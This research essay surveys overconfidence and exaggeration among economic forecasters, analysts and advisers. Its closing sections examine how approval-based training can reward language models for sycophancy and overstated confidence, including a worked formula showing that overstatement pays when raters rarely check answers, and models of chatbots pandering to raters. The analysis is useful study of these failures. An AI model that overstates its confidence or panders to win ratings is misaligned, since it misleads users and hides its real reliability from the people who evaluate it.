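The 1,318 forecasts cover only 33 years of growth, and the method assumes that forecasters all began each year with the same expectation. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters may start from different beliefs or use different economic models, in which case the estimate of exaggeration is too high.

Sincere overconfidence would produce the same weight. According to the estimates, a forecaster's private evidence has a typical error of 5.6 percentage points. If she believed the error was 3.6 points, she would give her evidence a weight of 0.27 even without trying to win anything.

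### When agreement looks like herding

Forecasters can agree without copying each other. If a company warns of weak sales, every analyst who follows it may cut her forecast the same morning. A test that doesn't control for this shared news will count their agreement as herding.

Honest forecasters also make similar forecasts when their private evidence is poor. Suppose the consensus for growth is 2%, with a typical error of one point, and each forecaster's own research has a typical error of three points. An honest forecaster gives that research a weight of one tenth and the consensus nine tenths. The forecasts then typically lie 0.3 points from their average, but miss actual growth by nearly a full point. Marinovic and colleagues point out that Guedj and Bouchaud, in an earlier study of analysts, took this combination of close agreement and large errors as a strong indication of herding.

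In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) designed a test that allows for shared information and for surprises that hit a whole industry. An honest analyst's forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, whether they lie above or below the consensus. If she exaggerates, more than half of her forecasts above the consensus will be too high, and more than half of those below it will be too low. If she herds, both shares will be less than half.

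An unexpected boom leaves most forecasts too low, so forecasts above the consensus look like herding and forecasts below it look like exaggeration. Bernhardt and colleagues offset these errors by averaging how often forecasts above the consensus prove too high and how often those below it prove too low, and they found that analysts exaggerate.

Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Zitzewitz (2001), who also found exaggeration in earnings forecasts. He compared how far analysts departed from the consensus with how far honest forecasts would have departed from it, given the public information at the time. But exaggeration doesn't prove that contests are the cause because, as Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge, forecasters who know their own ability may also exaggerate to signal it.

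*How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* (Cohn and Juergens, 2014) separates analysts' influence on each other from news that reaches them all. When one analyst's new forecast was a cent above another's latest, the other raised hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents on average. Influence alone isn't herding, because an honest analyst would also learn from a colleague. Cohn and Juergens found no support for the idea that career concerns cause analysts either to herd or to exaggerate their differences.

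The clearest evidence for herding comes from recommendations to buy or sell shares. In *Do Analysts Herd?* (2010), Jegadeesh and Kim found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. They infer that investors know analysts herd and discount recommendations that follow the crowd. The weaker reaction could also arise without herding, because an analyst who moves toward the consensus may be responding honestly to shared news that the price already reflects.

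### Careers, age and publicity

If employers punish bold forecasts, analysts should be most cautious when their jobs are least secure. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold ones, even after allowing for accuracy. Consistent with this, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

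The job losses are good evidence of an incentive to herd. The forecasts are harder to interpret, because analysts can have honest reasons to stay near the consensus. An inexperienced analyst may have weaker evidence, and one who publishes late has seen more of her colleagues' work. Boldness can also be a sign of good evidence. Marinovic and colleagues cite work by Clement and Tse in which bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than herding forecasts.

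Employers may also reward optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003) found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages, but that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus also made better career moves. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts covering shares that their own firm had underwritten. These analysts resemble the fund adviser on commission more than an adviser who wants to look well informed.

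Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that older and more established economic forecasters made more radical forecasts and were less accurate. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), his sample came from the *Business Week* survey for 1971 to 1992 and included 118 economists and 15 econometric models. For every ten additional years of experience, growth forecasts differed from the consensus by another 0.22 percentage points, when growth was often only 2% or 3%.

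Age probably wasn't the cause. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, but the 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names began to depart from the consensus much more. Lamont's explanation was that owners want publicity more than employees do. The sample is small, and people who found firms may already be unusually sure of their own judgment, but the timing fits the contest theory well. The radical forecasts were also inaccurate, so these forecasters probably didn't just have better evidence.

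Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, obtained results that contradicted Lamont's. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs this survey and publishes the forecasts without names. Stark argued that a difference in method between this survey and the one Lamont used could explain the conflicting results.

Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more dispersed than those in *Business Week*, even though anonymous forecasters can't win publicity. But people in the industry say that forecasters often submit the forecasts they have already prepared for publication. If so, comparing the two surveys can't show how forecasters would behave with nothing to gain.

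### Ranges that are too narrow

Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, which is different from exaggerating the estimate itself. The Philadelphia survey also provides evidence on overprecision, because it asks economists how likely growth, for example, is to fall within each of several ranges. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident and right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

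If errors follow a bell curve and the range each forecaster thinks most likely is centred on her estimate, her errors would be about two and a half times as large as she allows for.

Forecasts for the near future look much better. On Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, researchers compared the uncertainty reported by forecasters in the same survey with the size of their errors, using data from 1982 to 2022. On average, the two matched for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones (described in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*, 2024). The pooled gap between 53% and 23% may therefore differ greatly between short and long horizons. The measures also differ, since one counts how often the favourite range proves right and the other compares the typical error with the stated uncertainty.

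A contest over point forecasts gives forecasters no reason to announce a narrow range. Sincere overconfidence can explain both exaggerated forecasts and overly narrow ranges, because a forecaster who overrates her evidence will give it too much weight and be too sure of the result. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) take this view in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, a study of the Philadelphia survey.

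Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much, which fits both strategic behaviour and sincere error. They also found that forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to other public information. A model with overconfident forecasters explained this pattern, which existing theories didn't. So at least some of the apparent exaggeration in economic forecasts probably comes from what forecasters believe, and would remain if nobody ranked them.

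### A tournament with good calibration

Forecasters can do much better than this. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The forecasts came from a three-year tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. On average, forecasters gave their favoured outcome a probability of 65.4%, and it happened 63.3% of the time.

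The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams and gave some of them an hour of probability training that included a warning about overconfidence.

| Condition | Stated confidence | Correct | Gap in points (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
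| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted through the year. But even people with neither training nor a team were only about four points too confident, compared with 30 in the Philadelphia survey. Training and teamwork therefore can't explain most of the difference.

Tournament forecasters had different incentives. They knew that each day's forecast would receive a Brier score, and they regularly saw their results. Their pay didn't depend on accuracy. Anyone who stayed for the year and made at least 25 forecasts received $150 in the first year and $250 in each later year. Leaderboards ranked them, which could have encouraged exaggeration, but the rankings used average scores over many questions.

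Averaging scores over many questions makes exaggeration much less likely to win. Suppose two forecasters answer 65 unrelated questions, the number that the average participant answered, and both correctly believe that each event has a 60% chance. If one reports 60% every time and the other reports 70%, the bolder forecaster has a 60% chance of winning on any single question but only about a 19% chance of getting the better average score. With hundreds of rivals, a forecaster still needs luck to finish first, so some temptation to exaggerate remains.

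Some forecasters may have exaggerated to stand out. When forecasters said they were certain, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they said they were 95% sure. Their claims of certainty were least accurate early in a question's forecasting period, and Moore and colleagues compare them to "swinging for the fences" in baseball. In the third year, the organisers stopped ranking teammates against each other because they worried that the rankings encouraged competition within teams.

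The tournament differed from the Philadelphia survey in many other ways. Its questions had two to five possible outcomes and stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters could skip questions they knew little about and update their answers until the end, when some outcomes were nearly settled. The economists in the survey had to divide their probabilities among numerical ranges, sometimes for growth more than a year away.

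Tetlock's earlier survey is a closer comparison. It found that political experts were persistently overconfident about similar subjects. Moore and colleagues note that those experts lacked training, practice with probabilities, prompt feedback and rewards for accuracy. Every tournament forecaster received feedback and a Brier score, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed. But feedback doesn't seem to have kept improving calibration, since people with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one.

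## Do clients reward advisers for sounding sure?

Clients often reward advisers for sounding sure, especially when checking the advice is difficult or expensive. But they can penalize confident advisers after seeing them make mistakes. Clients also seem to care more about how sure the adviser is of herself than about whether her forecast expresses uncertainty.

The geopolitical tournament's organisers scored every forecast. Most clients can judge an adviser only by what the adviser says and perhaps a few outcomes, and psychologists have studied how people use this evidence.

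People often infer expertise from expressed confidence, a habit that Price and Stone named the *confidence heuristic* in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In their study, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who estimated how likely each of 24 stocks was to rise. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun's *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), the advisers agreed on whether each stock would probably rise, and both were right about 18 of them. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other added 15 percentage points to the first one's confidence. Two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also tended to think he had made more correct predictions, although both had made the same number.

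If the first adviser had been 75% sure about every stock and the second 90% sure, their Brier scores would have averaged 0.19 and 0.21. The second adviser, whom the students preferred, would have been the worse forecaster. But he would have come closer to the outcome on 18 of the 24 stocks, so he would have looked better to a student who compared the advisers one stock at a time. Sah and colleagues suggest this as one reason for his popularity.

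It makes sense for clients to trust confident advisers if competent advisers are surer than weak ones. Suppose that half of all advisers are competent, and that competent advisers sound sure 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. When an adviser sounds sure, a client should then raise the probability that she is competent from 50% to 67%. Confidence and accuracy often go together, although Sah and colleagues cite studies that found a weak link or none.

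Advisers can sound sure without being good at their job, so weak advisers can learn to do it as often as able ones. If they do, a client who keeps choosing advisers by how sure they sound will do no better than by hiring at random.

### A market for advice

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, let volunteers sell advice to each other. An early New Scientist account (reposted on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*) describes eight rounds in which people earned cash for guessing strangers' weights from photographs. In each round, a guesser bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

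The advisers stated their confidence by assigning percentages to ranges of weight. The psychologist Dan Ariely gives the example of an adviser who puts 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on another range. Before buying, guessers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights she had chosen. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers' answers became more precise over the rounds.

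In the second study, each adviser had a single customer, who could buy the advice or go without. Advisers were still overconfident, and this still helped them sell, but their answers no longer grew more precise over time. Each adviser now had to seem worth the price, but not surer than three rivals.

Advisers competing in a market have a reason to outdo each other, as forecasters do in a contest. But a forecaster still has to be right to win the contest, whereas an adviser makes the sale before anyone knows the answer. In a third study, Radzevick and Moore found that competition led to overconfidence even when the advisers differed in quality.

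In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers was stronger.

The clients weren't necessarily being foolish, because a few errors are weak evidence of how good an adviser is. An adviser whose favourite range is right 40% of the time has a 22% chance of missing three photographs in a row, compared with 34% for one who is right 30% of the time. Moore told a conference that following the most confident person often makes sense, since people give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. But competition makes confidence a weaker sign of knowledge, because it gives every adviser a reason to narrow her range regardless of how much she knows.

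### What clients do when they see the errors

Other psychologists have argued that overconfidence backfires once the audience discovers it, a view known as the calibration hypothesis. Tenney and colleagues tested this hypothesis in two experiments with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

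In the first experiment, 48 students each read one version of a transcript about a theft on a campus. When the witness made no mistake, students found her more credible if she was absolutely sure than if she admitted doubt. But in half the versions she got the time wrong, saying the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said he did. Students who read those versions found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one. Students were as likely to give a guilty verdict when an uncertain prosecution witness made this mistake as when a confident one made none.

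In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible. They had seen that the confident witness could be sure and wrong, so they doubted the rest of her testimony, even though they hadn't learned who was right about the accident.

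In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the particular speaker. People seem to learn this. In the experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds considered both a speaker's confidence and her accuracy, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

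In these studies, a well-calibrated speaker is confident when right and unconfident when wrong. This is more demanding than the usual definition, under which an adviser is calibrated if she says she is 95% sure and, over a long record, is wrong one time in twenty. But when she is wrong, she will look like the witness whom the students stopped believing.

Sah and colleagues suspected that confidence had helped advisers in some experiments and hurt them in others because their advice was harder to check in some than in others. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and her first five answers were either all right or all wrong. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five guesses. They later saw five more photographs, with advice but no feedback, and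 then rated her.

Advisers who had been right received an average credibility rating of 4.00 out of 5 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were not. Among those who had been wrong, the confident ones averaged 2.23 and the unconfident ones 2.84. The penalty for confident errors is reasonable because an adviser who is right 95% of the time would miss five in a row about once in three million attempts, whereas one who is right 30% of the time would do so 17% of the time.

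A second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants found out if the adviser had been right. Some were told after each guess, some were never told, and others could pay one lottery ticket to find out. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved on average from their first guess toward the adviser's figure, where 100% means adopting it completely.

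| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | Yes |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |

Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's figure, whether it was right or wrong. They were more cautious when rating advisers. They gave a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 out of 5 when they couldn't check her advice and 4.41 when they could see that she was always right, but they moved about as far toward her figure in both cases.

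Advisers' confidence also lowered the *verification rate*, the probability that a client checks an answer against the truth. Among participants who could buy feedback, those with an unconfident adviser bought it on 32% of the photographs, and those with a confident one on only 13%. An adviser who overstates her confidence therefore makes clients less likely to check her answers, and she benefits when they don't.

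At that price, declining to check was often sensible, and a client who takes a claim of 95% at face value expects to learn little from checking it. But an overconfident adviser gains most from this kind of client.

The ratings allow a rough estimate of how many clients would have to check an adviser's advice to remove the reward for sounding sure. Among people who saw no feedback, confidence raised an adviser's rating by 0.34 points. Among people who saw full feedback, it lowered the rating of an adviser who was always wrong by 0.59 points. If each client checks either everything or nothing, an adviser who is always wrong gains from sounding sure if fewer than about 37% of clients check. The threshold is about 60% for an adviser who is equally likely to be always right or always wrong.

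These thresholds are only illustrative, because the effects they are based on are small and uncertain. When people could buy feedback, they did so 22% of the time. Confidence made advisers more influential but had no clear effect on their ratings.

Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how the stocks had performed. Sah and colleagues point out that those students apparently had no money at stake. The two advisers also differed by only 15 points, perhaps too little for anyone to notice. Over five questions, an adviser who claims 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time has a 63% chance of getting at least four right, which looks much like the record of someone who is right 90% of the time. Clients can catch gross overconfidence quickly, but moderate overconfidence may go unnoticed for years in a field where outcomes are rare.

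### A confident adviser with an uncertain forecast

An adviser can confidently give an uncertain forecast. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons varied the adviser's confidence and the forecast's uncertainty separately, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, participants predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The advice always came from well-calibrated betting markets, and only the wording changed.

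Some advisers began with "I am not sure". Others stated the uncertainty in the forecast itself, for example by giving the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning or by predicting a range of points. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a post on the economist's blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes the results. Participants rated advisers lower when they said they were not sure and higher when they said they were very confident. But they rated a numerical chance above a flat prediction that the Cubs would win, and they didn't rate advisers lower for giving ranges.

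Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes one exception: participants disliked forecasts containing the word "probably". But when they had to choose, more than 80% picked an adviser who gave an approximate percentage over one who gave a flat prediction.

Clients may dislike false certainty and still pay more for an exaggerated probability. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, but their comparison doesn't support so broad a claim. They compared an honest 57% with a flat prediction, whereas the merger adviser is choosing between an honest 60% and an inflated 90%. In one of their own studies, people's preference for uncertain advice grew as the stated probability rose, which suggests that a client would prefer 90% to 60%. Radzevick and Moore's buyers compared advisers who had all stated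 percentages, and they favoured the most confident.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested the effect of adding numerical ranges to advice in 12 studies with 17,615 people. Participants made a forecast, such as the total points in an American football game, and then saw another forecast. Half saw only a best guess of, say, 45 points, while the rest also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

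In the ten studies about sport, people were about three percentage points more likely to adopt an adviser's forecast if it came with a range. The result didn't depend on whether they had seen the adviser's past performance. One study compared 75% ranges with 95% ranges, and the width made no difference. The advice usually came from a statistical model, and participants never had to choose between two advisers. An honest range therefore doesn't seem to reduce an adviser's influence when she has no competition, but she might still lose the client to a rival who gives a narrower one.

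Clients also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured how reflectively people think using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers were more expert, unless the context suggested that the outcome was predictable.

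This may help explain the results on sport. Most fans know that either team can win a baseball game, so an adviser who simply announces the winner may seem not to understand the game. A client who knows nothing about competition law has less reason to be suspicious when his adviser claims 90%.

Enjoying hard thinking doesn't seem to stop people from favoring overconfident advisers. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of that enjoyment, tended to like the overconfident adviser more.

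Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. Variation is a sensible thing to look for, because an adviser who claims 90% confidence in every prediction may not be able to tell easy questions from hard ones. Still, an adviser who learned that clients look for variation could fake it.

### Do advisers believe what they say?

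An adviser who overstates her confidence may be misreporting her belief or may sincerely be too sure. Radzevick and Moore's market provides some evidence that the overstatement is strategic. Advisers became more precise from round to round when they had rivals but not when they had a single customer, so practice at guessing weights can't easily explain the change. Gaertig and Simmons cite research by Van Zant and others as evidence that self-presentation drives at least part of advisers' overconfidence. They add that advisers presumably share people's general tendency to be too sure.

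The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a third possibility, that people may convince themselves first so that they can convince others more easily. Their belief is then sincere, even though the incentive to persuade helped produce it.

An experiment in Munich tested this idea with 288 people, who took an intelligence test in groups of four. Before anyone saw a result, the experimenters told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, under a payment rule that made a truthful answer the best one.

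Two people in each group of four are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. People with no one to persuade averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. That difference was barely significant, and it was not significant when one extreme answer was left out, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The Munich experimenters also tested whether believing a claim helps people persuade others of it. They gave the persuaders a hint about their result that was right only three-quarters of the time, so people who had done equally well formed different beliefs. For each percentage point that the hint added to a persuader's private confidence, listeners raised their estimate of her chances by about 0.3 points. Part of the effect came from the number she claimed, and part seems to have come from her manner.

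Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that made good news more likely, which may be one way people come to deceive themselves. The extra confidence made them more persuasive.

In the Munich experiments, people were about four to six points more confident when they expected to have to persuade someone. That is much less than the gap between the merger adviser's 60% and 90%, although confidence might rise more in someone who pitches for work every week.

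The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the adviser believes 60% but says 90% to win the work, paying her according to her Brier score gives her a reason to say 60%. If she believes 90%, she will still say 90% under that scheme. The client would then have to lower the figure himself based on her record, or she would need the kind of training that helped the tournament forecasters.

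Paying an adviser for accuracy may not help if the need to persuade has already changed what she believes. The Munich participants could earn money for a truthful private answer, but those who expected to persuade someone still gave higher estimates. A client might get a better answer by asking for an estimate before the adviser knows she will have to compete for the job.

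## Does training on approval give a model the same incentive as a human adviser?

Training on approval can reward a language model for overstating its confidence, much as a client can reward an adviser. If raters like answers that sound sure and rarely check them, overconfident answers will score highest. But the theory of human experts doesn't carry over unchanged, because raters often judge an answer before anyone knows whether it was right, and because a developer sets in advance how the model will answer, whereas an adviser decides anew with each client. Two economics papers from the end of 2026 study settings closer to approval training, and they appear to contradict each other. The better-informed chatbot tells the truth in one, while truthful reporting is never the best policy in the other.

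### Who plays the adviser

The merger adviser has evidence, a client who judges her, and a career that depends on his judgment. The table shows the counterpart of each when a developer trains a language model on approval.

| Part in the game | Human adviser | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The adviser | The model in training |
| Evaluator | The client | A paid rater, a user who clicks a rating, or the reward model fitted to their choices |
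| Employer | The client or the adviser's firm | The developer, which decides which version to release |
| When the truth comes out | Before the next contract, if at all | Usually after the rating, if at all |
| What a good rating brings | Fees, promotion, the next contract | An update that makes similar answers more likely |

An adviser protects her reputation because she wants the next contract, but training can make a model's answers sound more confident even if the model doesn't want anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, argues that training strengthens whatever internal patterns produce the behaviour it rewards.

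Selection continues when the developer chooses a version to release. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's checks before a release include capability and safety tests, reviews by expert testers, and trials that measure how long a small group of users stay and how they rate the answers. The expert testers sensed that something was wrong with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the company released it. A developer that relies on users' ratings at this stage selects for approval a second time. Its other tests can counteract this, because a version that pleased the raters may still fail a test of honesty.

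The comparison with a career is imperfect, because an adviser can work out, without trying it, that claiming 90% confidence will win the contract. Training can strengthen only the answers a model produces. The essay suggests that many current models finish training without some tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. This offers little protection against overconfidence, though, because a model's wording varies between attempts and some answers will be firmer than others.

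Developers also limit how far training can move a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually aims to raise the reward score without moving the model too far from a fixed earlier version. A slight preference among raters can still have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the firmer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. If the penalty for departing from the earlier version has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective multiplies the odds of a firm answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that used to give the firm answer half the time would then give it 88% of the time.

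### Ratings that come before the outcome

In the reputational models, the client learns whether the authority approved the deal and then revises his opinion of the adviser. A rater who compares two answers usually doesn't learn how either turned out. She also has less at stake than a client, because she won't act on the advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters may be inattentive or have aims of their own, so the feedback depends partly on how the developer recruits and pays them.

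Users often rate advice before they act on it. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a thumbs-down is often useful because it "usually means something went wrong". But users can only mark down faults they have noticed, so a confident error that a user discovers a month later will probably never reach the training data.

An experiment with a shopping chatbot shows how much the timing of ratings can matter. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had them question a chatbot that could see the products' features. The participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

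| Chatbot's training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 out of 5 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

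Another language model played the customer and gave the ratings used to train both chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from human raters. The main fault was also broader than overprecision. For example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. But a rater who can't see the outcome can't penalize unwarranted 90% confidence either.

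After a model is released, evidence about its performance may depend on what the user chooses to do. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), for instance, a user learns how well an AI agent performs only if she delegates the task to it.

### How much overstatement would pay

A simple calculation shows how a taste for confidence and a shortage of checking could combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates from any study. Suppose a model's own probability that its answer is right is p, and it states a confidence of c. The rater adds b × c to the score because she likes answers that sound sure. With probability v, the verification rate, she also checks the answer and subtracts λ times its Brier loss. The expected score is

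b × c − vλ[p(1 − p) + (c − p)²]

and the report that maximizes it is

c = p + b/(2vλ), or 1 if that is lower

With p = 0.6, b = 0.2 and λ = 1, the best report is 0.7 if the rater checks every answer, 0.8 if she checks half of them and 1.0 if she checks a quarter. Even a mild taste for confidence is enough to produce this overstatement. If the score is in reward-model points, a rater with b = 0.2 who never checked would choose an answer stated with certainty over one stated at 50% only about 52% of the time.

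Even when every answer is checked, a small overstatement always gains more than it loses, because the bonus rises steadily with stated confidence while the Brier penalty barely changes near the honest report. Brier's rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only when nothing else in the score depends on the report.

A reader who knew how much the model overstates its probabilities could correct some of the overstatement. If the rater checks half the answers, the model adds 0.2 to its probability, and the reader can subtract it. But the model reports every probability of 0.8 or more as certainty, so the reader can't tell a likely answer from a sure one. If the rater checks a quarter of the answers, the same happens to every probability of 0.6 or more.

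The illustration assumes that the verification rate is the same however confident the model sounds. But people in Sah and colleagues' experiment checked a confident adviser less often. If raters do the same, sounding confident also reduces the chance of a penalty, and the best level of confidence for the model to report is higher than the formula gives.

This calculation assumes that the rater simply likes confidence. In the reputational models, clients judge advisers by what their advice reveals about them. If the rater judged the model's answers that way, the direction of the distortion would be harder to predict.

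### Choosing between an informed chatbot and a guessing one

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) consider a rater choosing between two chatbots. One has the information needed to answer the question, while the other has none and can only produce something plausible. Each gains only if the rater chooses it. She wants the informed one and has a rough idea of the answer, but doesn't know which chatbot is which.

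Suppose the question is what share of a country's electricity comes from dams, and every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The rater has a hunch that is always within 25 points of the truth. If the informed chatbot is truthful and only one chatbot's figure is within 25 points of her hunch, she knows to choose that chatbot. If both figures are that close, each chatbot is equally likely to be the informed one.

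Whether honesty can last depends on what she does in these ties. If she tosses a coin, the guessing chatbot does best by giving the figure most likely to be close to her hunch. A figure of 50% is within 25 points of it half the time, but a figure of 100% only a quarter of the time, so the chatbot has an incentive to stay near the middle. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering and interpret it as a form of sycophancy, although the chatbot has no access to the rater's hunch and can only give a figure she is likely to find plausible.

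In the equilibrium that is best for the rater, she favours the more extreme figure (the one farther from 50%) when both are plausible. The farther the guessing chatbot's figure is from 50%, the less often it is plausible, but the more often she chooses it when both figures are plausible. For this example, the paper's formula implies that when the guessing chatbot's figure is plausible, she chooses it 42% of the time if it is 50% and 83% of the time if it is 100%. The guessing chatbot therefore has the same 21% chance of winning whatever figure it gives, and in equilibrium it gives each figure as often as that figure is true.

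The informed chatbot then does best by telling the truth, because the true figure is always within 25 points of the rater's hunch and a false one might not be. Extreme figures have an advantage in ties, which makes up for that risk when a chatbot is guessing, but not when it knows the true figure and can give an answer that is sure to be plausible.

The rater picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure, including a debate between the two chatbots, would do better. Her own knowledge matters more than the procedure, since she would choose correctly 91% of the time if her hunch were always within 10 points of the truth.

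Human experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model generally can't be relied on to tell the truth, because their payoff is the client's opinion of them. A client who thinks two advisers are equally likely to be good has to give them equal reputations. But a rater who must choose between two such advisers can favour either one, which lets her offset the advantage of playing safe.

But she doesn't have to use it that way. In a tie she gains nothing from choosing the more extreme answer, and a real rater might just as easily choose the one that sounds familiar. There are also worse equilibria, including one in which the answers contain no information and she chooses at random. So a developer couldn't assume that comparing answers side by side would produce honesty.

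The setting also differs from ordinary training, where raters often compare two answers from the same model, so there may be no informed chatbot to find. Hörner and Onuchic extend their result to a weaker chatbot that has some information, but only if it knows nothing relevant that the stronger one doesn't. The proof fails if the two chatbots have independent evidence.

Reputation restores some of the caution. Suppose the rater initially thinks one chatbot is twice as likely as the other to be the informed one. In the electricity example, the favoured chatbot then gives only figures between 25% and 75% when it is guessing, while its rival still uses the full range. This suggests that a trusted system should invent more conventional answers than an unknown competitor. Researchers could test this by changing the names that raters see.

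### A model that falls short of its advertising

A user who consults only one chatbot can't compare its answer with another's. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study a company that advertises how reliable its model is, perhaps by publishing its scores in graduate mathematics. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable on tax. The company wants her to think it is, and decides in advance how the model will turn its estimates into answers. She knows this policy and judges each answer by how likely it is to have come from a model as good as advertised. The company's payoff doesn't directly reward agreement with her.

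The earlier growth forecast fits Cheng and Reshidi's setting. The user expects 2%, and the model's research points to 4%. Both have a typical error of one point, so the honest answer gives them equal weight and is 3%. Cheng and Reshidi call the research's weight in this answer, 0.5, the *domain precision*. A model as good as advertised would have better research and give it a weight of 0.9, the *advertised precision*, so the same finding would lead it to answer 3.8%.

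Honest answers from the weaker model therefore stay closer to what the user expects. Their standard deviation around that expectation is 0.71 points, compared with 0.95 for a model as good as advertised. This gives the company the same reason to exaggerate as an adviser who knows her own ability.

Cheng and Reshidi show that the company's best policy minimizes

loss = D(Q, P) + D₀E[v] + E[v(r − t)²]/(2w)

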